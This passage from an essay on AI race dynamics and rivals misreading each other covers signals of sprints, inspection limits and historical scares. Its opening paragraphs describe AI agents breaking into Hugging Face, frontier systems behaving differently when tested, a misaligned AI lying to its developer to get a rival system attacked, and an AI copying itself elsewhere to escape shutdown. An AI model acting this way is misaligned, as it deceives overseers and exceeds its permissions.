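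The developer could also be wrong about its own AI. Training rewards a system for what it does, but its reasons remain largely unknown, and Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior. A misaligned AI trying to eliminate a competing AI could tell its developer that the competitor was misaligned, and a sincere developer might then attack the safer of the two systems.

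Preparing an AI to fight a state's rivals may make it less safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states trying to deter each other would want AI systems that strongly favor their own side and police the other, which could encourage those systems to seek power. They are unsure how much difference deterrence would make, however, because states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway.

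The Hugging Face attack was a small version of this problem. One agent refused to take part because it judged another agent's behavior to be malicious, but its refusal did not stop the others. If it had tried to stop them by deleting their messages or interfering with their work, OpenAI's engineers might have seen only one more agent tampering with systems it had no permission to touch. If it had reported the attack instead, the engineers would have more easily recognized it as a defender.

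A developer with evidence that a rival's system is misaligned could take it to the rival and to other governments before acting, and ask them to shut the system down. A well-meaning rival could then fix the problem itself, and the developer would gain no new power over anyone. But this would take time, and a misaligned system that learned of the warning could use that time to copy itself elsewhere.

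## Whether careful frontier work can be told apart from a sprint

A developer deciding whether to trust, threaten or warn a rival first has to judge what the rival is doing. Careful frontier work and a sprint differ most in what happens inside the company, such as how long it tests a system and whether it stops when a test goes badly. Outsiders mostly see chips, buildings, job advertisements, papers and products, which can look much the same either way.

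Identifying a sprint would not reveal whether the developer was acting out of fear or ambition, but an outsider who mistakes careful work for a sprint may start a race that neither side wanted.

### Signs that fit both readings

| What an outsider sees | Cautious reading | Reckless reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Growing compute (computing power)** | The developer has more customers, or its safety experiments need large models. | It is preparing a training run that will put it far ahead. |
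| **Secrecy** | It is keeping dangerous methods from criminals and careless developers. | It is hiding how far it has got and how little it has tested. |
| **Hardened security** | It wants to stop thieves from stealing its models. | It wants to protect a bid for dominance from sabotage. |
| **Safety research that also raises capability** | It wants systems that do what people intend. | It wants more useful systems and calls the work safety. |
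| **AI systems used for AI research** | It needs them to keep testing and alignment work up to date. | It is starting the self-improvement that could make a small lead decisive. |
| **Cyber capability built to test defenses** | It wants to find weaknesses before attackers do. | It is building a weapon. |
| **A model withheld from release** | The model failed a safety test, or criminals could misuse it. | The developer is keeping its best system for its own use. |

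Computing power is the easiest of these to see, but it reveals little about purpose. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, roughly estimates that more than five million GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, are dedicated to AI in the United States. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. About one person in ten worldwide now uses large AI models, so a new data center may simply be meant to meet that demand.

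Judging a model's abilities by trying it out has also become harder. Since late 2024, developers have built models that can spend extra computing power on reasoning before they answer. Pruet and colleagues note that a model can do many tasks with more reasoning that it fails with little. An outsider with a small budget may therefore underestimate what a developer can do with the same model and a whole data center.

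In the early history of nuclear weapons, secrecy was at first a sign of caution and later a sign of a bomb project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts that the physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret before anyone had built a bomb, hoping to prevent a catastrophe. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, and warned Stalin that the silence meant a bomb project. He was right, although the silence had begun as a precaution. Some scholars in Hatz's review also warn that secrecy can destroy the trust cooperation requires.

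*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI from attack, lists managing the security dilemma among the conditions for success. It also recommends stating red lines clearly but keeping response options and intelligence sources secret.

Hardened security may be less ambiguous than the other signs. Karl Mueller, one of MAIM's early critics at RAND, points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, 2025) that most measures that protect AI from attack add little offensive military power, and that many threaten nobody. Such measures should mainly alarm a government that was relying on sabotage to stop a sprint.

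Safety research is an ambiguous sign of caution because a system that follows instructions better is also a better product. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, grew partly out of alignment research and helped make chatbots popular. Even sincere safety work can increase danger. Hatz describes a model of a technology race in which spending on safety encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, which can raise the overall risk. An outsider who sees a large safety budget therefore also needs to know whether the developer is using the added safety to go faster.

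*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that using AI coding agents to build AI may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. But a careful developer that refused to use these agents would fall behind in safety testing too. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that software defenders use to detect security vulnerabilities may also help criminals find and exploit them.

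Withholding a model can look generous, calculating or both. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for most of 2019, saying that it feared misuse, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. A rival would have a more serious worry today, because a developer can use an unreleased model in its own research. The rival could not tell whether the developer was leaving the model unused or using it to build the next one faster.

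### How two readers of the same signs end up apart

Two outsiders can see the same facts, reason correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose both think there is a 20% chance that a rival is reckless, meaning that it is sprinting. They then learn that it is expanding its data centers. Each new sign changes the odds of recklessness by this rule:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{reckless})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{cautious})}$$

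A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Both readers expect 90% of reckless projects to expand. The first thinks 80% of cautious projects expand as well, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 0.9/0.8 = 0.28, a 22% chance. The second thinks only 20% of cautious projects expand, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 0.9/0.2 = 1.125, a 53% chance.

If two more signs follow, each equally informative and independent of the others, the readers move further apart.

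| Signs seen | Reader who thinks 80% of cautious projects show each sign | Reader who thinks 20% do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 22% | 53% |
| Two | 24% | 84% |
| Three | 26% | 96% |

The readers began with the same suspicion of the rival and the same view of how reckless developers behave. They disagree only about what a cautious developer would do. If both would start racing once they thought a sprint more likely than not, the second would start after one sign and the first after twelve. To race, they would have to expand, and the rival would then have to interpret that expansion.

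Nobody has measured how often cautious developers expand, but there are reasons to expect that they often do. Companies that worry about safety say they need to stay near the frontier to study dangerous systems and influence their competitors. A security seeker that distrusts its rival will also expand. The second reader's assumption would hold if caution usually led developers to slow down, but the current race offers few examples of that. People who consider their own country harmless may still find the assumption natural, because they don't see why a cautious rival would need to keep up.

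The second reader may also count the same evidence several times. A large new data center can bring tighter security and more AI-assisted research, whatever its purpose. If all three signs follow from one decision to expand, they should count as one, and this reader's estimate should be 53% rather than 96%. Intelligence reports that list every new chip order, guard post and research program can therefore make a weak case look overwhelming.

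The first reader can also go wrong, because assuming that every sign is ambiguous makes it easy to miss a sprint. If cautious projects really do expand only 20% of the time, a rival that has shown three independent signs is almost certainly sprinting, but the first reader still thinks it probably is not.

Under the second reader's assumptions, seeing a rival hold back when it could expand should lower the estimate from 20% to 3%, compared with 11% for the first reader. Mueller doubts that people weigh evidence so evenly. He writes that foreign audiences can almost always find words or actions that fit their existing suspicions, and that restraint may not change their impressions much. A government that treats expansion as proof of a sprint and restraint as a trick is no longer learning from its rival's behavior.

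### When civilian and military uses look alike

Inspections could in principle replace some of this guesswork. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that whether rivals will accept them depends partly on the technology. Almost all technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and they ask why states have managed to control only some of it by treaty.

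Part of their answer is distinguishability, by which they mean how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. They judge it by the technology's physical features, how states develop it, where and how states deploy it, and how quickly it can be converted from civilian to military use. A battleship, for example, has heavy guns and armor that a cargo ship lacks. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union kept their missiles in underground silos but launched civilian rockets from large sites above ground.

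The other part is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Widespread use makes inspections riskier. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones may also learn how the country makes its other military drones, or pick up trade secrets that help a foreign competitor. States need to reveal enough to show they are complying, but anything they reveal may help an adversary.

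The two properties combine in four ways.

| | Uses are easy to tell apart | Uses are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Treaties are easiest. *Long-range missiles from the 1970s.* | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. *Nuclear technology.* |
| **Widespread use** | States can check from a distance or limit inspections. *Warships between the world wars.* | A "dead zone", in which states need intrusive inspections but cannot tolerate them. *Anti-satellite weapons.* |

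Nuclear technology shows that ambiguity alone doesn't prevent agreement. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on inspections. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb. The inspections were acceptable because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's army.

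Satellites were a harder case because a net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for capturing satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Three years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with highly intrusive inspections of their intermediate-range missiles, so hostility between them cannot fully explain their failure to agree on a ban in space.

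Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found that states had reached agreements on almost none of those in the dead zone. They used their own judgment to decide which technologies belonged there, and they do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. But the pattern fits what governments said in private as well as in public.

They put AI in the dead zone because inspectors would need to see the inner workings of an AI system to know what it was for, and because the same systems are likely to run through much of a country's economy and armed forces. They argue in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would fail for these reasons. Such a body might have to examine algorithms, training data and planned uses to check a frontier model.

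AI may also pull other technologies into the dead zone. A crewless ship doesn't need the cabins and life-support systems that help identify a warship, so a navy could add missiles to a crewless cargo ship without changing its appearance much. Someone could turn drones that monitor crops into a military swarm, perhaps in hours instead of months.

Deliberate choices could make military AI easier to identify. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry verifiable digital marks, use distinct hardware or run on separate networks. Companies might join to sell to governments or to avoid exclusion from markets. The missile silos offer some encouragement, because governments buried their missiles to help them survive an attack and made them easier to recognize as a side effect.

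The cartel would address only part of the problem between rival AI developers, because a sprint can take place entirely within a civilian company. A commercial lab that skipped its safety tests would show no sign of military work, but its next model could still escape control or give the lab's government a decisive advantage. An outsider would need to tell careful civilian work from reckless, which is harder than telling civilian ships from warships.

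The proposal also assumes that leading countries will reach milestones at nearly the same time and that companies will publicize their breakthroughs. It acknowledges that the cartel would not work if cheating could quickly bring a large advantage. People who expect a sudden leap to superintelligence think cheating could do this, so they have little reason to rely on the cartel. It looks much more promising to those who expect gradual progress.

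Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when inspections are impossible, states should regulate what others do with a technology instead of who has it. A cyberattack is easier to observe than a model that could carry one out. However, states can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for many attacks, but it would be too late for a system that nobody can stop.

### AI in Jervis's four worlds

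If outsiders cannot tell careful frontier work from a sprint, AI belongs in the doubly dangerous world when offense has the advantage and in the less dangerous one when defense does.

The evidence on whether AI favors attackers or defenders differs by domain, and it most clearly favors attackers in cyberattacks on weakly defended targets. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to protect everything, and that many organizations struggle with even basic security. AI could also carry out an attack in minutes, before human defenders could respond. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a technology company without human direction.

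Better-defended organizations may fare differently. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers tend to gain at first and defenders later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that this helps only organizations that invest in defense. Some firms spend heavily on it and pay researchers to find unknown flaws. If the leading AI developers do the same, the balance between them may favor defense much more than the balance between a skilled attacker and an ordinary hospital does.

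*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) adds that the cyber balance between attackers and defenders depends on the costs of building and managing capabilities, which vary between organizations. Frontier models will favor attackers if they lower attackers' costs faster than defenders'. A single estimate of the balance would therefore be of little use in assessing any particular pair of rivals.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that in biology, offense already has the advantage and AI may increase it. This is thin evidence, and it concerns the spread of disease more than a contest between two developers. But a government that feared biological attack would have another reason to worry about a rival's AI.

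Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for defense. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensors ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, submarines designed to last for decades might then face sensors their designers had not expected until much later. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker could not test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. If he is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion.

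The balance also depends on whether AI improves gradually or in a sudden leap, which nobody yet knows. Pruet and colleagues treat the timing and size of AI's military effects as open questions.

On this evidence, AI belongs in the doubly dangerous world for cyberattacks on weak targets, and probably in the milder world for relations between nuclear powers. But beliefs about offense may matter more than the facts, as they did in 1914. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already broken into its systems, so both sides could expect to win. A government that believes a lead will be decisive will act as if it is in the doubly dangerous world.

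In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals have or want. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might shorten that period. But hurrying is one of the main signs of a sprint, so her proposal would help only if the race became transparent before its speed alarmed anyone. Miles Brundage also replies in his own chapter that speed already leads developers to cut corners.

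### Signs that do separate the types

The difficulty of telling careful work from a sprint can be overstated. Almost every sign in the first table concerns what a developer owns or builds. Its decisions when caution puts it at a disadvantage may be much more revealing, but outsiders would need access to records that companies normally keep private.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it | Access needed |
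|---|---|---|
| **Does the developer stop when a safety test fails?** | Test results alongside the dates of training and release decisions | Evaluators inside the company |
| **What is its computing power for?** | Records of how much goes to training, customers and safety work | Data center logs, or trustworthy devices on the chips |
| **What happens to a model it withholds?** | Records of who uses the model internally, and for what | Internal logs and interviews with staff |
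| **What does it do with the security flaws it finds?** | Reports to the companies whose software has the flaws | Partly public, though unreported flaws stay hidden |

Suppose that 60% of cautious developers would delay a valuable model after a failed safety test, but only 5% of reckless ones would. If an evaluator confirmed one such delay, the odds that the developer was reckless would fall by a factor of twelve. The first reader, whose estimate was 26% after the three earlier signs, would lower it to 3%. The second would go from 96% to 65%, and then to 14% after a second confirmed delay, if it was independent of the first. Good evidence can therefore persuade even very suspicious readers, but it has to be far stronger than the evidence that alarmed them.

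Evaluators need access because a delay alone doesn't show why a developer withheld a model. The delay becomes informative when an evaluator can see that the model failed a test, that the developer had planned to release it, and that the developer did not keep using it in secret. A sprinting developer could fake some of this evidence, so it is most useful when faking it would set the developer back. Deliberate signals depend on the same principle.

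These questions may also demand less disclosure than arms control in the dead zone would. An evaluator could confirm that a company stopped after a failed test without copying its algorithms. Measuring how much computing power goes to safety would be harder, because someone would have to examine the research closely to decide whether it was safety work. Hatz describes a study of nuclear safety cooperation that found a similar difficulty. With more complex safety technologies, countries needed close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each risked exposing sensitive information.

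The West German example suggests that a cautious developer might still accept inspection, because being mistaken for a sprinter could provoke a race or an attack. But *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, argues that a state must often make itself more vulnerable to a possible aggressor to prove its peaceful motives. An AI developer that opened its data centers would be similarly exposed if the inspectors were also looking for something to steal or sabotage.

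States might instead seek assurances about the effects of AI development. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses promises that AI will not significantly upset the balance of power among major states, and narrower ones that a state's AI will not threaten others' sovereignty, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Devices built into AI chips might help back up such promises by showing how a state was using the chips. Neither kind of promise would require states to know a rival's intentions, but a state that kept both could still lose control of its system.

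Two American companies can check on each other more easily than two governments can. A regulator or an auditor could examine both companies' records and tell each what it needed to know about the other without revealing the other's secrets. Washington and Beijing have no authority above them to do this, so they would have to admit each other's inspectors, agree on a neutral body or rely on monitoring devices that neither could secretly alter.

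## How far rivals have misread one another

It is hard to prove that rivals have misread one another, even if careful frontier work and a sprint look so alike from outside that such mistakes should be common. Proof requires evidence of what the rival actually wanted or could do, and archives may stay closed for decades. Distrust alone isn't enough, because a suspicious party is sometimes right. Some of the best documented mistakes were about how far a rival had got, not what it intended.

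### OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI was founded in response to Google, which had bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk wrote in a 2016 email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news. These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a deposition for the case, he said his conversations with Google co-founder Larry Page had alarmed him because Page did not seem to take AI safety seriously.

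OpenAI's founders were right that Google was ahead. They were wrong if they thought its lead would last, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 before Google had a comparable public product. It is harder to establish what DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wanted. DeepMind's founders had made Google promise to set up an ethics board and not to use their technology for military purposes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had then spent years asking Google for more legal independence, partly because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. That doesn't sound like an attempt to gain sole control of AI, although someone who wanted control for himself might also have asked for independence.

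The emails show distrust more clearly than misreading. Altman's worry would have made sense even if everyone at DeepMind meant well, because Google could overrule them. OpenAI's founders also came to have similar suspicions about one another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk that he and Greg Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". He said this was why they did not want to give Musk the power to create one either. They had worked with Musk for almost two years, so unfamiliarity can't explain their suspicion.

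Anthropic's founders knew their rival even better because they had worked at OpenAI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes their departure to alarm at OpenAI's pace of progress. Dario Amodei has given a slightly different account in interviews. He has said that his group believed strongly in making models larger, but thought that safety work had to accompany this and that a company's leaders need to have trustworthy motives. Outsiders can't check his judgment of OpenAI's leaders, but he based it on years of contact. It would be odd to call it a misperception just because OpenAI's leaders disagree.

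Both companies nevertheless added a competitor to the race. OpenAI was founded to keep Google from dominating AI, but its release of ChatGPT pushed Google to release its own chatbot within months. Better information about DeepMind might have calmed Musk, but it could not have removed Altman's objection to Google's power.

### What China wants

The most important belief about rivalry between states is that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. Americans made such claims well before there was much evidence for them. According to Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

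In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-like program to build AGI. According to an essay by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, concludes in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*) that the picture of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made it a national priority. They thought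 there was a race to AGI, but that it was between American companies.

Chinese policy documents largely fit this account. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through an economy over decades. Transformer adds that the government had made no concerted move to centralize computing power, as a serious state project would require. Funding was also modest: Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, had raised a total of about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

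These sources are not fully independent of one another. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also cite his work. But reporters with no stake in his argument have described China similarly. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Chinese officials are focused on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

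There were also signs in 2026 that China was moving toward AGI. Its new five-year plan, published in March, says the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. Kumari, in *Beyond AI*, notes that the plan lists AI alongside quantum technology, fusion, brain-computer interfaces and other fields, so this is hardly a crash program. In September, however, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. CursDeGuvernare's *Planul pe 5 ani al Chinei privind AI și cipurile* describes a state plan, released the same month, to increase computing power substantially and give Chinese chips and electronics an overwhelming advantage over foreign rivals by 2030.

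Chinese state spending has grown as well. enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, relaying reporting by The New York Times, says state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or roughly $8 billion a year. In 2025 the government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions more. American private investment in AI reached $285 billion that year. The same article says China's leaders still put practical applications ahead of AGI.

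Chinese companies have gone further than their government. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers doubt that it was announcing a change of policy. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That would be only partly reassuring, since a company that automates its own research could reach superintelligence without aiming for it.

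The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. This is compatible with much of what Ó hÉigeartaigh found. China is plainly competing in AI, and some of its companies want AGI. But the stronger claim, that Chinese leaders are trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate, lacks public evidence. Americans who were sure of it in 2024 had probably misread those leaders. This isn't certain, because a government can hide a program, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat. But a secret program to reach superintelligence first would need a great many advanced chips, and Chinese companies were short of them.

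A misreading of this kind can also be self-fulfilling. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant pointed to the first line of the new American AI Action Plan, which says the United States is in a race for global dominance. The participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If China is openly racing in 2028, the American officials of 2024 will look farsighted, and it will be hard to tell how much of the race they caused.

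### The surprise at DeepSeek

In January 2025 many Americans discovered that they had underestimated China's AI developers. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on the day of President Trump's inauguration, and it came close to OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. Many investors and officials had assumed that Chinese developers were much further behind and that American chip controls would keep them there. DeepSeek had published the model, so anyone could download and run it to check that these assumptions were wrong.

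R1 came as a surprise even though DeepSeek had not kept its work secret. The month before, it had released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a long paper on how it trained V3. Few people outside the field had paid attention.

Within a few weeks, some of the people who had underrated DeepSeek were greatly overrating it. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. Many people took this for the cost of developing the model, though the report said plainly that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

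News of DeepSeek's ability also changed what people said about China's aims. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said that R1 showed "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's order on AI. R1 did show that the gap was small, but it provided little evidence about whether Beijing wanted superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he wants to build AGI, but according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, the government responded to models like V3 by promoting the use of AI more strongly. Chinese companies soon added DeepSeek's models to products ranging from WeChat to air conditioners.

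### How Beijing read the call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman called for slower AI development. China's government saw the idea as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance", according to Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. The state newspaper Global Times was harsher, calling the American companies' appeal a Cold War manual for holding back China's AI and keeping Washington's monopoly on advanced technology, as Miele (2026) reports in *La strategia cinese per l'IA*.

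Beijing was partly right. Amodei had asked for chip controls to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible, and an unbiased Chinese official could conclude that the plan would keep China behind.

It is a misreading to treat the safety argument as a mere pretext for a coordinated American bid for dominance. OpenAI had paused some of its own training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the American government did not want a slowdown at all. A coordinated bid would presumably have had the president's support, but Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that rushing rules into law would lose the race to China.

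Beijing may also have understood the call correctly. Xi Jinping had warned of a "loss of control" in June, and the 2025 safety framework from China's internet regulator had described AI that might one day compete with humanity for control. According to Mint, the people building and regulating China's leading models do not intend to slow down while those models trail American ones. A government whose developers are behind has reason to refuse a slowdown whether or not it thinks Amodei is sincere, and accusing him of seeking dominance is a convenient way to refuse. Without internal papers to check them against, the public statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

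Americans have been just as quick to suspect the other side's influence behind calls for caution. Trump said that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centers. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated campaign to persuade Americans to stop building data centers. In both Washington and Beijing, people who argue for caution risk appearing to serve the rival's interests.

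### Three cases with better records

Older rivalries offer a check, since historians have seen documents from both sides.

Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They had good reason, because Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938. Albert Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt the next year helped start the work that became the Manhattan Project. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. In *Alsos* (1947), Samuel Goudsmit writes that he and other Allied investigators learned how little the Germans had done from papers captured at Strasbourg in late 1944. British recordings of captured German physicists, who could hardly believe the news of Hiroshima, also suggest that the German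 project was far from a bomb.

The Allies read Hitler's intentions correctly but overestimated his progress toward an atomic bomb. Correcting the error did not stop the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that there was no German bomb to fear, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

The missile gap was a larger error about numbers. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, using photographs from the first spy satellites. The United States had been ahead all along, and later evidence suggests that perhaps four of the Soviet launchers were ready for use.

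The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged belief in the missile gap by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, had given some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap, and as president he continued a large buildup after satellites had shown that it did not exist. AI companies likewise talk up their progress to investors, as Khrushchev did his rockets, and some also gain from fear of China, as the Air Force stood to gain from fear of Soviet missiles.

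Able Archer 83 is the least certain case. In this November 1983 exercise, NATO rehearsed the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. It did not intend to attack, but Soviet intelligence had spent two years looking for signs of a surprise nuclear strike, and the Soviet military put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. An American intelligence review board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" without meaning to. Nate Jones, in *Able Archer 83* (2016), also takes the danger seriously. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), finds no good evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack. American intelligence had reached much the same conclusion in 1984.

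The dispute is partly about which Soviets were afraid. Officers assigned to look for warning signs may have been frightened while the Politburo was not. Whatever the leaders thought that week, President Reagan seems to have learned something about Soviet fears. He wrote in his diary on 18 November that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them no one intended to.

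These cases probably make misreading look more common than it is, because historians write much more about groundless scares than about periods when two governments understood each other. Rivals have also underestimated threats, as the United States did for years with the Soviet biological weapons program.

### The biases Jervis names

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis argues that decision makers tend to see others as more hostile, centralized, disciplined and coordinated than they are. From outside, accidents, quarrels between departments and a company's private ambitions all look like parts of one plan.

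This second bias matters a good deal in AI. The 2017 story about a Chinese AGI project credited China with a unified national effort that nobody has been able to find. Beijing's response to the pacing call grouped two company heads with a president who had rejected their advice. Writers on AI safety show the same bias. In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, Oly objects to an otherwise good letter from a safety organization because it treated "the US" and "China" as more coherent agents than they are.

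Jervis also observes that people who don't hide their intentions tend to assume others see those intentions accurately. Amodei explained at length why he wanted a lead, and may have expected readers in Beijing to believe him. When others do something unwelcome, people usually attribute it to the others' nature and overlook their own part in it. An American who sees China spending heavily on chips may interpret it as a drive for supremacy, although American export controls gave China a strong reason to make its own.

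People forget that evidence that fits their theory may fit another just as well, so a developer that believes its rival is racing can see each new data center as further proof.

*The Damocles Delusion* finds that a sense of national power makes people rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs, and so see larger threats. The evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and American documents from the Cold War. If the finding carries over to AI, Americans may fear China partly because the United States is ahead.

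Putting the decision to a committee doesn't seem to help. The Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues found in three large experiments that groups were as prone as individuals to biases that favor hawkish choices. More diverse groups did no better. In another study by Kertzer and colleagues, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information.

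### Does it help to see the other side's view?

The usual advice for avoiding these errors is to imagine the situation as the rival sees it. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), a survey experiment on members of the public in China and the United States. They found evidence of the security dilemma, which was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

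Taking the other side's perspective significantly changed which policies people preferred, but often toward escalation. The direction depended on what they already believed about the rival. Someone who thinks China is afraid will imagine a frightened China and want to reassure it, while someone who thinks China is ambitious will imagine an ambitious China and may become more alarmed. People learn no new facts about a rival by imagining its perspective, so doing this can't correct a false belief about what the rival wants.

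Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other remedies on the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that scholars expect to soften the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and how each side's fear increases the other's. None easily reduced the sense of threat. The fourth result is the most discouraging, because that prompt essentially explained the security dilemma to the participants.

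By contrast, *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint on the South China Sea dispute that reanalyzes existing survey data, finds that perspective-taking made people less willing to escalate, though nationalism was the more consistent influence. It has not been peer reviewed, so it doesn't outweigh the published result, but it suggests that the effect may vary with the analysis as well as the audience. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for American policymakers on how people in the two countries perceive each other, likewise treats perspective-taking as a remedy with risks of its own.

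These experiments tested ordinary citizens, who do not decide how fast to train a model. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars overstate how differently the two groups decide, so this limitation weakens the experiments less than it might seem. Still, officials can ask for intelligence and people at AI companies can call a former colleague at a rival, whereas survey respondents trying to judge what Beijing wants can rely only on what they already believe.

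## Whether fear leads to preemption

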